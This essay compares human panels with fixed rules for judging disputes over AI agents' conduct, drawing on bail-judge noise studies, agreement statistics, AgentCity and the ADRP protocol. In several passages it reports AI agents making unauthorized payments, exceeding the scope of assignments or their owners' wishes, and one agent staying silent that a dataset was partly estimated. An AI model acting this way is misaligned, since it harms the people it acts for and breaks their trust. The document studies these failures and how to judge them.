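# Human adjudication of AI agent disputes, and what is lost when a fixed rule replaces the judge

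## AI agents, their owners and the people who judge them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, contracting or changing files, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Its owner is the person or organisation that it acts for and that others can trace its conduct to; much of the literature calls this party the "principal". When there is a dispute over an agent's conduct, or an agent is alleged to have broken an agreement, someone has to work out what happened from the evidence and decide the consequences, including who bears any loss. This is called adjudication. Courts and arbitrators have long done it for people. Some researchers who design rules for AI agents want a panel of people to do it for agents too, but when they test the design they replace the panel with a fixed rule.

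### A dispute over a dataset

In an invented case, a company that plans bus routes tells its agent to buy two years of hourly passenger counts for every stop in a city, for no more than $4,000. The agent finds a supplier's agent offering such a file for $3,600. It asks only whether the coverage is complete, and the supplier's agent replies that the file has a figure for every stop and every hour. The two agents agree, the payment goes through, and the file arrives on time, in the right format, with the right number of rows.

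A week later an analyst at the bus company notices that about a third of the figures are estimates rather than counts. A small program filled them in from neighbouring stops. The company says the file is useless for planning routes and wants its money back. The supplier answers that it offered a figure for every stop and every hour, and delivered exactly that.

The bus company owns one agent and the supplier owns the other. The gap-filling program also has an owner, even though the supplier's agent set it up rather than anyone at the supplier. An ownership chain is the record linking every agent, and every tool or sub-agent it creates, to an owner. Here it runs from the gap-filling program through the supplier's agent to the supplier, so the supplier cannot avoid responsibility by blaming software that has no money of its own. The evidence record consists of the bus company's instruction,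 the listing, the messages between the agents, the payment and the file itself. The adjudicator is whoever reads that record, hears both owners and decides. If the supplier has put down a deposit, the adjudicator may take part of it as a penalty, which engineers of such systems call slashing.

The adjudicator has many other options. It could order a full or half refund, or have the supplier hand over the real counts it has and refund the rest of the price. It could also let the bus company bear the loss, on the ground that the company's agent asked a sloppy question and got a true answer.

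Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, describes a household example of the same problem. A user asks an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that removes the checked bags without notice. The user had authorised the spending, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman argues that existing card-dispute procedures may offer some remedy but do not clearly settle who should bear a loss caused by the agent's judgment.

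AI agents have already made real trades on a small scale without anyone checking them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the company gave 69 of its employees a budget of $100 each and had its Claude models buy and sell the employees' belongings for them. The agents worked from interviews of less than ten minutes and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking their owners to approve any of them. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. This was a friendly office experiment, but a stranger who had paid real money for a second snowboard might well have wanted a refund. Anthropic observes that the policy and legal frameworks for such agents do not yet exist.

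The same trial included parallel runs that randomly assigned each participant a stronger or a weaker model to represent them. Nobody carried out the deals from these runs. The stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker one sold it to the same buyer for $38. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant an even deal. This is a problem for any system of adjudication that relies on complaints, because people who do not know they have lost out will not complain.

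### Detecting, verifying, adjudicating, enforcing

People who talk about "catching" a misbehaving agent tend to treat four separate acts as one, but a system can do one well and another badly.

Detection means noticing that something is out of the ordinary. A monitoring program might compare an agent's current behaviour with its past behaviour and raise an alert when they differ. The alert can trigger a freeze, which halts the agent or the task until someone reviews it. An alert is a reason to investigate, but an innocent agent doing something new can also set one off. In the dataset case, the analyst noticed the problem. A monitor would probably not have raised an alert, because the supplier's agent was selling files in its usual way.

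Verification means checking an output against a specification. Software can count the rows, test the date range and confirm that the file is the one the supplier promised. The bus company's file passes all these checks. It would also have passed if every figure had been an estimate, because the specification didn't require measured figures.

Adjudication deals with the questions that verification leaves open. In this dispute, the adjudicator must decide whether a promise of complete coverage amounted to a promise of real counts. The adjudicator must also decide whether the supplier's agent should have mentioned the estimates without being asked, or whether the bus company should have told its own agent what the figures were for. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, who describes this work as establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility,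 and both "formulating and applying" standards for judging conduct. If no one has yet decided whether sellers of data must label their estimates, the adjudicator has to formulate that standard.

Enforcement carries out the decision, for example by issuing a refund, deducting money from a deposit or removing the agent from the market. It can fail even when the decision is sound, for instance if the supplier has emptied its account. Software can also enforce an unsound decision perfectly within a second.

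Better records help the adjudicator, up to a point. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, a problem that speakers discussed at a November 2026 banking conference, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Google's Agent Payments Protocol addresses this problem with cryptographically signed mandates, which record what the user asked for and approved. But Wagman points out that a signature cannot prove that the agent read the user's wishes correctly or acted in the user's interest. In the dataset dispute, a signed mandate would prove that the bus company asked for "hourly passenger counts for every stop", but the adjudicator would still have to decide whether an estimate is a count.

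### Accountability as a relation

This section uses "accountability" in the sense Mark Bovens defines in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a single person, such as a superior, or a body such as a court or an audit office. Bovens was studying European government, but scholars of many other institutions have since taken up his work. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, he calls this relation accountability as a mechanism, to distinguish it from accountability as a virtue, the quality people are usually praising when they call someone accountable.

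Under Bovens's definition of accountability, the actor must face possible consequences, but the forum need not impose any in a given case, so an actor whom the forum questions and clears has still given an account. Someone other than the forum can impose the consequences, as when an ombudsman reports and a parliament acts, so different bodies can adjudicate and enforce. A public log of every transaction an AI agent makes is useful to a forum, but openness alone does not create accountability. Someone in particular must have the job of reading the log and asking questions.

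The forum does not have to be the actor's principal. Parliament delegates power to a minister and then calls the minister to account, whereas a court judges people who never worked for it. The dataset dispute includes both kinds of relation. The bus company is its agent's principal and can also act as its forum by asking why it settled for such a vague answer. The two owners answer to the adjudicator, who is not the principal of either side.

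The agents still have a good deal to contribute to that second relation, as the table sets out for the supplier's side.

| Part of the relation | The supplier's agent | The supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Created the gap-filling program, answered the question about coverage, agreed the price | Put the agent to work and set its instructions |
| Explanation | Supplies its logs and any reasons it recorded at the time | Owes the adjudicator the explanation and must stand by it |
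| Questioning | Can answer questions about what it did and in what order | Answers for what it knew and what it allowed |
| Judgment | Its acts are the subject matter | Is the party whom the decision binds |
| Consequences | A freeze, or a lower reputation score and so less work | Pays the refund and loses the deposit |

Researchers disagree about whether a software agent can be accountable. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) argues that accountability has meaning only for natural or legal persons. In its example of a car with a safety driver that might hit a pedestrian, it rules out every technical component, which leaves Uber, Volvo and the driver as candidates. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, ask what a software agent would need to take part in giving and demanding accounts. Part of their answer is that an agent that may later have to explain itself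 should choose plans that include logging, and decide as it works what information to keep.

A fictional earthquake illustrates the idea. A supply robot arrives hours late, and the condition of the wounded worsens. The human operator asks the robot why it took a roundabout route (a rescue robot was blocking the direct one) and why it did not request a new aerial survey before setting out. The robot cites a rule that allowed such requests only when its map was at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator changes the rule, sends a large drone with the supplies and orders more frequent mapping, which means postponing maintenance. Some days later, several mapping drones stop working because they missed that maintenance. The operator's supervisor finds that the operator never consulted a technician, and the operator now has to explain the decision.

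Nobody in the story pays a fine, but a penalty is only one possible remedy. Cranefield and Oren list four, borrowed from work on public services: redress, sanctions, compensation and a guarantee that the failure will not recur. For the bus company, these might be a file of real counts, a deduction from the supplier's deposit, money for the wasted week, and a rule that listings must label estimates. The bus company may well care more about one of the other remedies than about the penalty.

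The two positions are closer than they look, because an agent can supply most of the explanation while its owner pays, much as an employee testifies and the employer settles. The strict view is hard to avoid for compensation, since any refund has to come out of the owner's money. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational software agent to put more effort into tasks for which it is accountable, to avoid sanctions. That holds only if someone has built the agent to take sanctions into account, whereas an owner already has a reason to avoid losing a deposit.

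### Approval beforehand and judgment afterwards

"Human in the loop" describes any arrangement in which a person must decide, or can overrule, before a consequence takes effect. The phrase covers both approving an agent's action before it happens and judging the action afterwards, before a penalty takes effect.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet lets the company's agents pay merchants, but only after the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, as Steele reported at the November launch (*OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). Purchases can also be judged after payment, because buyers keep their existing card protections for eligible disputes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026).

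A manager at the bus company who was asked to approve the purchase would have seen the price, the supplier's name and the words "every stop and every hour", and would almost certainly have approved it, because the problem was in a file that no one had opened. An approver decides only whether to go ahead, usually in seconds and based on a forecast, while someone who judges afterwards has the file and both owners' accounts, and can choose among remedies.

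Approval can also make responsibility less clear in a later dispute. If the manager had pressed yes, the supplier could argue that a person read the offer and accepted it. *Designing Accountable Systems* argues similarly that the car's manufacturer may like keeping a person in the loop precisely because the manufacturer is then not clearly accountable when the technical system makes wrong decisions.

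People in the payments business expect users to approve fewer of their agents' purchases individually. In The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* (June 2026), the Visa executive Forestell imagines an agent offering to stop checking with its user after the user has approved a thousand purchases. Wagman thinks approval of every purchase will not last and should not, because an agent that needs it is only a faster checkout button. Fewer approvals would leave more mistakes for someone to sort out afterward.

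AgentCity, a 2026 proposal for governing agents that belong to many different owners, has a panel of people decide disputes and sends the penalties up the ownership chain to the owner. In the planned experiments, software decides by a fixed rule instead, and the penalty falls on a simulated owner. The designers list as a limitation that the chain of accountability ends in "a deterministic decision model, not actual legal consequences", and they write that this inflates the adjudicator's consistency compared with real use.

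A deterministic decision model is a rule that always gives the same decision for the same inputs. It would decide the bus company's complaint the same way every time, which no panel of people could guarantee. The company's reason for wanting the figures would affect the decision only if a programmer had made it an input. If AgentCity scores well at settling disputes, part of the score may come from the rule's consistency, and the people who would replace the rule in actual use may not be as consistent.

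## Consistency, accuracy and agreement between judges

Repeatability is how often an adjudicator reaches the same decision when given the same file twice, as when the bus company's complaint comes back a month later with nothing changed. Consistency is how often an adjudicator gives the same decision in different cases that are alike in every way that matters. If a second supplier has also sold estimates as counts, it should be treated as the first one was. Agreement is how often separate judges reach the same decision on the same file. Accuracy is how often decisions match the correct outcome, in disputes where someone can establish it.

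A deterministic decision model always gives the same decision on the same case, as do its copies, but that does not make the decision accurate. A rule that rejected every complaint would be just as consistent.

Accuracy is hard to measure because it requires a known correct answer. A dispute over the number of rows in a file has one, but a dispute over whether a seller must label its estimates may not. Researchers therefore often measure agreement between judges instead, and it is easy to mistake high agreement for evidence that the judges are right.

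### Bias and noise

About a third of the figures in the dataset dispute were estimates, so suppose the right refund is a third of the $3,600 price, or $1,200. A rule that always refunds half the price awards $1,800, which is $600 too much every time. Statisticians call a steady error like this bias. A human adjudicator might award $1,200 on average, but noise, meaning variation unrelated to the case, could make the award $600 on some days and $1,800 on others.

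Mean squared error puts the two on one scale. It is the average of the squared distance between the award and the right amount. If X is the award, θ the right amount and E[X] the adjudicator's average award, then:

E[(X − θ)²] = (E[X] − θ)² + Var(X)

Mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise variance. This holds because each error is the difference between the award and the adjudicator's average award, plus the difference between that average and the right amount. Squaring this sum gives the square of each part plus a cross term, which averages zero because awards above and below the average cancel out.

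If the correct award is $1,200, a rule that always awards $1,800 has a mean squared error (squared bias plus variance) of 600² + 0, or 360,000. A person who awards $600 or $1,800 with equal chance has the same mean squared error, 0 + 600². Averaging several decisions reduces only the person's error, because the rule awards $1,800 every time. If three such people decide separately and average their awards, the variance falls to a third and the typical error drops from $600 to about $350.

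The identity also holds for yes-or-no decisions if "uphold" is coded as 1 and "reject" as 0. Mean squared error is then the error rate. A judge with an 85% chance of getting a given case right has an error rate of 15%, of which 2.25 points are squared bias (0.15²) and 12.75 points are noise (0.85 × 0.15). A fixed rule that gets a case wrong gets it wrong every time, so all of its error on that case is bias.

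### Three people and one rule

A rule might decide 80% of cases correctly and always give the same answer to the same case, while three human judges are each right 85% of the time. If the judges' errors are independent, any two of them will agree in 74.5% of cases (0.85² + 0.15², the chance that both are right or both are wrong). All three will agree in only 62%. Someone who saw only these agreement rates might well prefer the rule, even though each judge is more accurate.

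Suppose each judge on a panel of three has an independent 85% chance of deciding any dispute correctly, and a fixed rule is right 80% of the time. The panel's majority is right when all three judges are right (0.85³, or 61.4%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.85² × 0.15, or 32.5%), which is about 94% of the time. In a thousand disputes, the rule would decide 200 wrongly and the panel about 61. If the same disputes were heard again, the panel would reverse itself on about 114 of them, while the rule would produce the same decisions as before.

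The advantage depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that all three people misjudge the same 10% of cases, perhaps because they had the same training, and err independently on the rest just often enough that each is still right 85% of the time. The table compares this panel with the others.

| Judges | Each one is right | Any two agree | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
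| Three people with independent errors | 85% | 74.5% | 93.9% |
| Three people who all misjudge the same 10% of cases | 85% | 90.6% | 89.2% |
| Three people who make all the same errors | 85% | 100% | 85% |
| Three copies of the fixed rule | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Further down the table, the judges agree more often but their majority decisions are less accurate. If their shared blind spot covered 20% of cases, the panel could not be more accurate than the rule, even if its members judged every other case correctly.

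Errors that judges share can come from the case record as well as from the judges themselves. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a design in which reviewers of a frozen task work from a sealed snapshot of the agent's reasoning, messages and tool calls. If the decisive fact is missing from the snapshot, a larger panel will miss it too.

### How consistent human judges are

The 85% figure and the assumption of independence are invented. Measurements of real people suggest that their judgments are very noisy. *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier studies that found a correlation of only 0.61 between pathologists' assessments of the same biopsy sample at different times. Experts' estimates of how long the same programming task would take varied by 71%. People also tend to greatly underestimate how inconsistent such judgments are.

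Bail decisions are closer to what a panel on agents would do. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, between 2020 and 2025. After a hearing, the magistrate either released the defendant on a personal bond, which requires no money up front, or set a secured bond, which does. The researchers could not give two magistrates the same case, so they matched similar ones. About 1,000 times for each pair of magistrates, they took a case decided by one and found two similar cases, one decided by the same magistrate and one by the other. The matching gave extra weight to details such as the type of offence and the defendant's age.

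Individual magistrates decided similar cases the same way about 76% of the time, with most magistrates between 60% and 80%. Different magistrates agreed on similar cases only about 55% of the time.

Much of the difference between magistrates was systematic. For 17 of the 21, a small decision tree, with at most five yes-or-no questions in a row, reproduced at least 85% of the decisions the researchers tried to model. But the trees differed, and those for two magistrates gave opposite answers in 94% of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger. Defendants cannot choose their magistrate, so they experience these differences as luck, even if each magistrate is following something close to a rule of their own.

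These figures are less precise than they look, because the matched cases were similar rather than identical and the data omitted much of what magistrates heard in court. For example, two men faced the same class of charge for assaulting a family member. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and the other had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child. Only the first got a personal bond, which is consistent with the difference in severity. On the other hand, Manchanda and colleagues had already excluded about 18% of decisions because no good simple model could predict them, so the 76% covers only the more predictable decisions.

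The researchers also compare the 55% with random guessing, as if chance would produce 50%. But 82.5% of the decisions went against a personal bond, so two decisions picked at random from the whole set would match about 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175²). This benchmark is rough because it gives busy magistrates more weight than the matching did, but it makes the 76% look much less impressive. The 55% between magistrates would make sense if some of them grant personal bonds far more readily than others.

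An experiment can avoid the matching problem by giving everyone the same case. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had put to 31 US federal judges. The appeal had four versions, which varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent, as law students had done in the original experiment. Posner and Saran tried several kinds of prompt, but none made the model decide more like the judges.

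Their follow-up used a case in which a driver injured a friend while giving him a lift, and the question was which jurisdiction's law applied. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the study compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges, and the model was right every time. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, according to an account of Posner's April 2026 lecture in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

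This scoring treats the outcome required by the governing rule as the correct answer. By that standard, the judges were noisy and the model made no errors. If a good judge should sometimes bend a rule for a sympathetic party, however, the war crimes experiment shows a bias in GPT-4o. Posner himself doubts that people want perfect rule-following, and asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" For a close call, he wants a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it".

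The choice of answer key matters just as much in sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. Because there is no correct sentence to compare against, the study measures accuracy against the judges' average. Averaging 123 sentences removes nearly all the noise but none of the bias that the judges share, so a model could score well by reproducing that bias.

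### The case for the rule

Defenders of fixed rules can argue that inconsistency between human judges is unjust however accurate the panel is. If two suppliers sell the same kind of padded dataset, and one loses its deposit while the other keeps it, the first has a grievance even if the penalty was correct, because the outcome depended on who was on duty. The panel being right 94% of the time does not answer that complaint. In bail hearings, a defendant may stay in jail because of which judge heard the case.

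Equal treatment is widely expected. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues build on work on noise by Kahneman and his co-authors, who argue that insurers and credit-rating agencies expect identical cases to get similar if not identical treatment, whichever employee handles them. Researchers who study fairness at work also count consistency as part of a fair procedure.

A rule is also easier to inspect and repair. Manchanda and colleagues point out that anyone can read a simple published formula, run it on a huge set of cases to look for racial bias, and argue about the weights. Nobody can examine a magistrate's judgment this way. In the example above, the panel's errors are random, so they have no common cause to fix. The rule would repeat its 200 errors per thousand cases whenever the same cases recurred, so a programmer who understood one error might be able to correct a whole class of them.

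People are not necessarily more accurate than a fixed rule, although the example assumed they were. Manchanda and colleagues cite an analysis of bail data which estimated that machine learning models could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. A rule that performed this well would be both more consistent and better than the people it replaced.

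This is a strong argument against treating human review as the gold standard merely because it is human, but it is weakened by its reliance on the word "identical". A rule treats cases alike when its inputs are alike. The two assault cases in Harris County had much the same recorded inputs, yet giving both men the same bond would have been unfair. No test of repeatability can detect that kind of mistake, because the rule makes it the same way each time. Manchanda and colleagues do not propose replacing magistrates, and they think people must remain available to correct bad data and respond to unusual circumstances.

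There are also ways to reduce noise while keeping people in charge. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 643 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments and then review their estimates. Some saw a machine's estimate, and others saw pairs of apartments that they had ranked differently from most people. In both groups, the final estimates were more accurate and agreed more closely than those of people who reviewed their estimates one by one. The machine's estimate had the larger effect, but choosing the pairs required no knowledge of the true prices. A panel could therefore use the same technique in disputes with no known answer, by comparing two of its past penalties side by side. Accuracy could not be checked in such disputes, though, so the panel could only count on more consistency.

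### When disagreement shows that a case is hard

Suppose three people judge the dataset complaint and split two to one. The disagreement is an error if the dissenter misread the listing, or would decide the other way a month later with nothing changed. But the dissenter may consistently hold that a buyer who wants counts should ask for them, while the other two consistently hold that a seller should label its estimates. In that case, they disagree because this market has no settled standard. More care from the reviewers would not remove the disagreement, though a ruling that later panels follow might.

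The magistrates' data also give reason not to treat every odd decision as a mistake. Manchanda and colleagues read the records of 100 decisions that their models could not predict and traced every one to a form error, charges in another county or a detail from the hearing that the database lacked. Decisions that looked random therefore often had a reason, though this does not prove that the magistrates decided those cases well.

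Disagreement among human judges can also predict where a model judge will have trouble. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, compares a model judge with five people who labelled 100 records of agents' work. The five were unanimous on 68 records, and the model matched them on 67 of those. Across all 100, the model looked much worse when measured against the majority label, which doesn't distinguish a unanimous vote from a three-to-two split. It wrongly flagged nine of the 26 agents that the majority had cleared, but in eight of those cases one or two of the five people had flagged the agent too.

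In the three-person example with independent errors, unanimous verdicts are right 99.5% of the time and two-to-one verdicts only 85%. A system could therefore withhold the heaviest penalties when the panel splits. With the shared 10% blind spot, though, unanimous verdicts are right only 88% of the time, so unanimity is much weaker evidence when judges share blind spots. A single deterministic rule gives no such indication of reliability, because its verdict on the dataset complaint would have the same form as its verdict on an empty file.

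### Checking the simulated adjudicator against people

In AgentCity's planned experiments, a simulated adjudicator stands in for the human panel. It is software that applies a fixed rule, with thresholds that come from just 30 labelled scenarios. Ruan and Zhang, who designed AgentCity, acknowledge that it may do better than people would under time pressure. They therefore say that readers should treat its recovery rate, the share of disrupted tasks that adjudication restores, as an upper bound. They have also committed to having three people judge 50 alerts selected at random from the log of the second planned experiment. A later paper will report how far the three agree, alongside the simulated adjudicator's decisions on the same alerts, and will compare the time people take with the software's processing time. The April 2026 version of the proposal has no figures from this check because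 it came out while the experiments were still running.

The planned measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is how often two people's decisions on the same alert differ. Expected disagreement is how often two decisions picked at random from all those made would differ. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means more disagreement than chance would produce. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites three certified psychiatrists who rated language models' responses on mental health and reached an alpha of −0.203. Alpha works with any number of judges, even when some ratings are missing. It can also count some disagreements as worse than others, which would suit AgentCity,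 where the outcomes after a freeze range from clearing the agent to ending the mission.

Any two of the three people in the worked example disagree on 25.5% of cases. If half the alerts are real violations, pairing verdicts at random would give 50% disagreement, so alpha is 1 − 0.255/0.5, or 0.49. If 90% of the alerts are real violations, each person upholds 78% of them, random pairing would give about 34% disagreement, and alpha falls to 0.26. Alpha falls only because the mix of alerts has changed, since each person is as accurate as before and their majority is still right 94% of the time.

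*Measurement Without Validity* gives an alpha of 0.67 as the minimum for exploratory work and proposes 0.80 where scores decide on deployment or compliance. With an even mix of alerts, the panel with independent errors falls below both thresholds. The panel with the shared blind spot reaches 0.81 and meets both, although its majority makes more mistakes. The alpha from AgentCity's three reviewers, whether high or low, would therefore not prove how well a human panel decides.

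Alpha for the three reviewers also doesn't show how the simulated adjudicator compares with them. That requires comparing its decision on each alert with theirs. In the worked example, if the rule's errors are independent of the panel's, the two disagree on about 24% of cases, and the panel is right in roughly four out of five of those. Real data would show how often the two disagree, but not which was right. A simulation can help because its designers know which agents they set up to misbehave, and so know the correct decision for at least some alerts.

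Fifty alerts are too few to measure agreement precisely. If the simulated adjudicator matched the human majority on 45 of the 50, the agreement rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 96%. Narrowing the margin to about three points either way would take nearly 400 alerts. A sample of 50 is even less adequate for rare, serious decisions. If one alert in twenty called for ending a mission, a random 50 would contain two or three of them on average, and about 8% of such samples would contain none.

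An overall figure can also hide a failure on one type of case. *APort Vault* (2026) tests whether AI agents make unauthorized payments. Two model judges reached a respectable overall score of 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement between two raters, but kappa ranged from 0.17 to 0.99 across the test's five levels. One of the judges missed more than a third of the forbidden transfers that a mechanical check had confirmed. This did not affect the benchmark's headline results, which rely on the mechanical check. The team had also planned about 300 evaluations labelled by people but, as the paper acknowledges, did not complete them in time. AgentCity's plan for 50 is more achievable but has not been carried out yet.

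### Judging the same cases again

Researchers can use a log of past cases to change the judge while holding everything else fixed. Epstein (2026) did this in *Thumb on the scale*, using an exercise modelled on wargames, whose umpires have long had to decide what a move achieves with no correct answer to consult. A player proposes an action and states its odds of success, an adjudicator turns these into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die decides whether the action succeeds. Epstein took 378 logged actions from nine games, kept every die roll, and had other adjudicators set the targets again, so any changed outcome came from the adjudicator.

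In one case a player claimed a 60% chance and rolled a 10. The rulebook set the target at 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, using its own judgment, set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the same roll failed.

Running the same model a second time changed 3% to 6% of outcomes when the model started from the rulebook's number and could adjust it, and 14% to 16% when it set the number itself. Much of a judge's consistency therefore came from the procedure. Epstein tested only AI judges, but the same would probably hold for people, and a human panel with written guidelines might come closer to the simulated adjudicator's consistency than a panel without them.

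A panel of four models changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes. Twenty-four actions went from failure to success and 16 from success to failure, so total successes rose only from 271 to 279. AgentCity's recovery rate is also a total, so a human panel could restore as many tasks as the simulated adjudicator while clearing different agents and penalising different owners. Only comparing their decisions on each alert would reveal the difference.

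There was almost no correlation (0.02) between the spread of the four models' ratings and whether the panel departed from the rulebook, although Epstein had also expected wide disagreement within the panel to mark the fragile rulings. In *ScopeBench*, by contrast, disagreement among the human annotators did mark the cases that gave the model judge trouble. The four models could declare themselves unsure, but none came close to doing so in 1,511 rulings.

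Conclusions based on few rulings were fragile. One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings, and its frequency changed whenever a judge ran a second time. Another depended on 190 rulings and changed in only one repeat, by a single game. AgentCity's eventual results should likewise come with the number of adjudicated alerts each one depends on. Epstein had neither a human panel nor an answer key, and warns that stable rulings are not necessarily correct.

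*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026), a study of bargaining between AI agents, shows how a judge can be consistent but still slightly wrong. The study ran 1,049 games in which one agent tried to get money from another that held $100. A model judge read each of the holder's replies twice and recorded how much money the holder had committed. The two readings matched on 98.4% of 8,882 turns, and a third reading settled the others.

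Two people then labelled 300 of the turns by hand. On 60 randomly chosen turns, the judge's amounts matched theirs 95% of the time, almost as often as the two people matched each other. Its average error was 22 cents. All its errors were in the same direction, which makes them bias in the sense used above, and reading each reply twice could not have revealed this.

Sadab and colleagues had picked most of the other 240 turns because they looked difficult. Over all 300, the judge's match rate fell to 74%, while the two people still matched each other 95% of the time. Kappa on whether the holder had committed any money fell from 0.86 to 0.41. The added turns were hard for the model but apparently not for people. AgentCity's 50 random alerts will resemble the easier sample of 60. A second batch of alerts close to the rule's thresholds, reported separately, would test the simulated adjudicator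 where replacing people is most likely to change the result.

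## Which disputes fixed rules can settle and which need judgment

A fixed rule loses little when the signed record already contains the answer. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes a protocol for disputes over what AI agents buy from one another, and tries to identify such cases in advance. In a "cryptographic-class" dispute, a program can work out the result from signed records by checking whether the signature fails, the agent's authorisation has expired, the timestamps are in an impossible order, or the purchase falls outside machine-checkable limits. ADRP forbids sending these disputes to an arbitrator. A "semantic-class" dispute is about whether a delivery met its terms, and an arbitrator must decide it. This class covers poor quality, unclear terms, missed deadlines, and goods that meet every stated term but do not serve the buyer's purpose.

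Stone separates the two because a signature does not prove that an agent did what its owner wanted, which is much the same reason Wagman gave. Stone also reports that about 40% of cases at Kleros, an online arbitration service, depend on unclear terms, but cites no dataset for the figure.

ADRP is one vendor's proposal, not an adopted standard. Stone works for SwarmSync.AI, which would also choose the first pool of arbitrators. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and a draft lapses after six months unless its author renews it. Stone intended the April 2026 version for the Standards Track, but the September version is only informational. *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025), a draft from a second vendor, proposed automated filing and resolution of agents' disputes and was due to lapse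 in April 2026.

In ADRP, human arbitrators decide semantic disputes, which need judgment, only when the purchase is over $1,000. Panels of AI models decide the rest. Stone's example is a $250 hotel booking. The owner asked for a room in "Portland", meaning Oregon, and the agent booked one in Maine. The order contained no check that could have caught the mistake. The AI panel finds the order ambiguous and the agent's choice reasonable. It gives the owner $175 and the hotel's side $75, a split that signatures and timestamps could not have determined. The owner also loses half of the $25 filing fee.

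### A late payment, a missing file and a useless dataset

Suppose the bus company owed $3,600 by noon on Monday and the ledger shows that it paid on Tuesday. A program can calculate how late the payment was by subtracting one time from the other. Stone still puts missed deadlines in the semantic class, but allows a program to settle them if the order states the deadline. This caution makes sense because a late payment can be the other side's fault. If the supplier's agent sent the wrong account number, the payment would still be late, but it would be unfair to charge the bus company a late fee.

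A dispute over a missing file is almost as easy to settle. Unless the supplier's agent has a signed receipt carrying the file's digital fingerprint, the buyer gets a refund. The case is harder if the supplier posted the file at a link that expired before the buyer's agent opened it. Both logs are then accurate, and the outcome depends on who bore the risk of the link expiring. If the terms cover that, the program can still settle the case.

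The useless dataset passes every automatic check. ADRP has a category for this complaint, "fitness for purpose", which must go to an arbitrator. But another provision resolves a dispute automatically when all the agreed checks pass. Stone does not say which provision prevails, so it is unclear whether the bus company gets a hearing or the supplier is paid automatically.

If the complaint did reach arbitration, human arbitrators would hear it because of the file's price, and the filing fee would be $360. The company would have 14 days to complain, and its analyst found the problem after about a week. If the file had cost $900, the company would have had 72 hours.

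### What legal theory adds

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that general rules have an "open texture", meaning that they are clear in ordinary cases but not in unusual ones. His example was a rule against vehicles in a park, which plainly covers a car but perhaps not a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that this happens because rule writers cannot know every combination of facts that will arise, and have not settled what they want in an unforeseen case until it arises. People who banned vehicles to keep the park quiet had never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in a toy. Similarly, whoever first wrote "complete coverage" into a data listing may never have weighed cheap, usable estimates against real counts.

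Hart still thought rules were useful, because most cases are ordinary and people need rules they can apply to themselves without asking an official. He also imagined a world with a finite number of features, all known to the rule-makers, where a rule could settle everything in advance. A simulation is close to that world because its designers choose the features. In an experiment such as AgentCity's, cases that a fixed rule's author could not have foreseen will therefore be rare unless someone deliberately adds them.

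The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow asked a different question in *Rules versus Standards* (1992), which was when each form costs less. For Kaplow, the difference lies in when the law gets its content. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because someone fixed the content before anyone drove. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because a court works out afterwards what counted as excessive. Rules cost more to write, and standards cost more to apply. If F is the cost of writing each one and c the cost of each dispute under it, the rule becomes cheaper once the number of disputes n satisfies:

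n > (F_rule − F_standard) ÷ (c_standard − c_rule)

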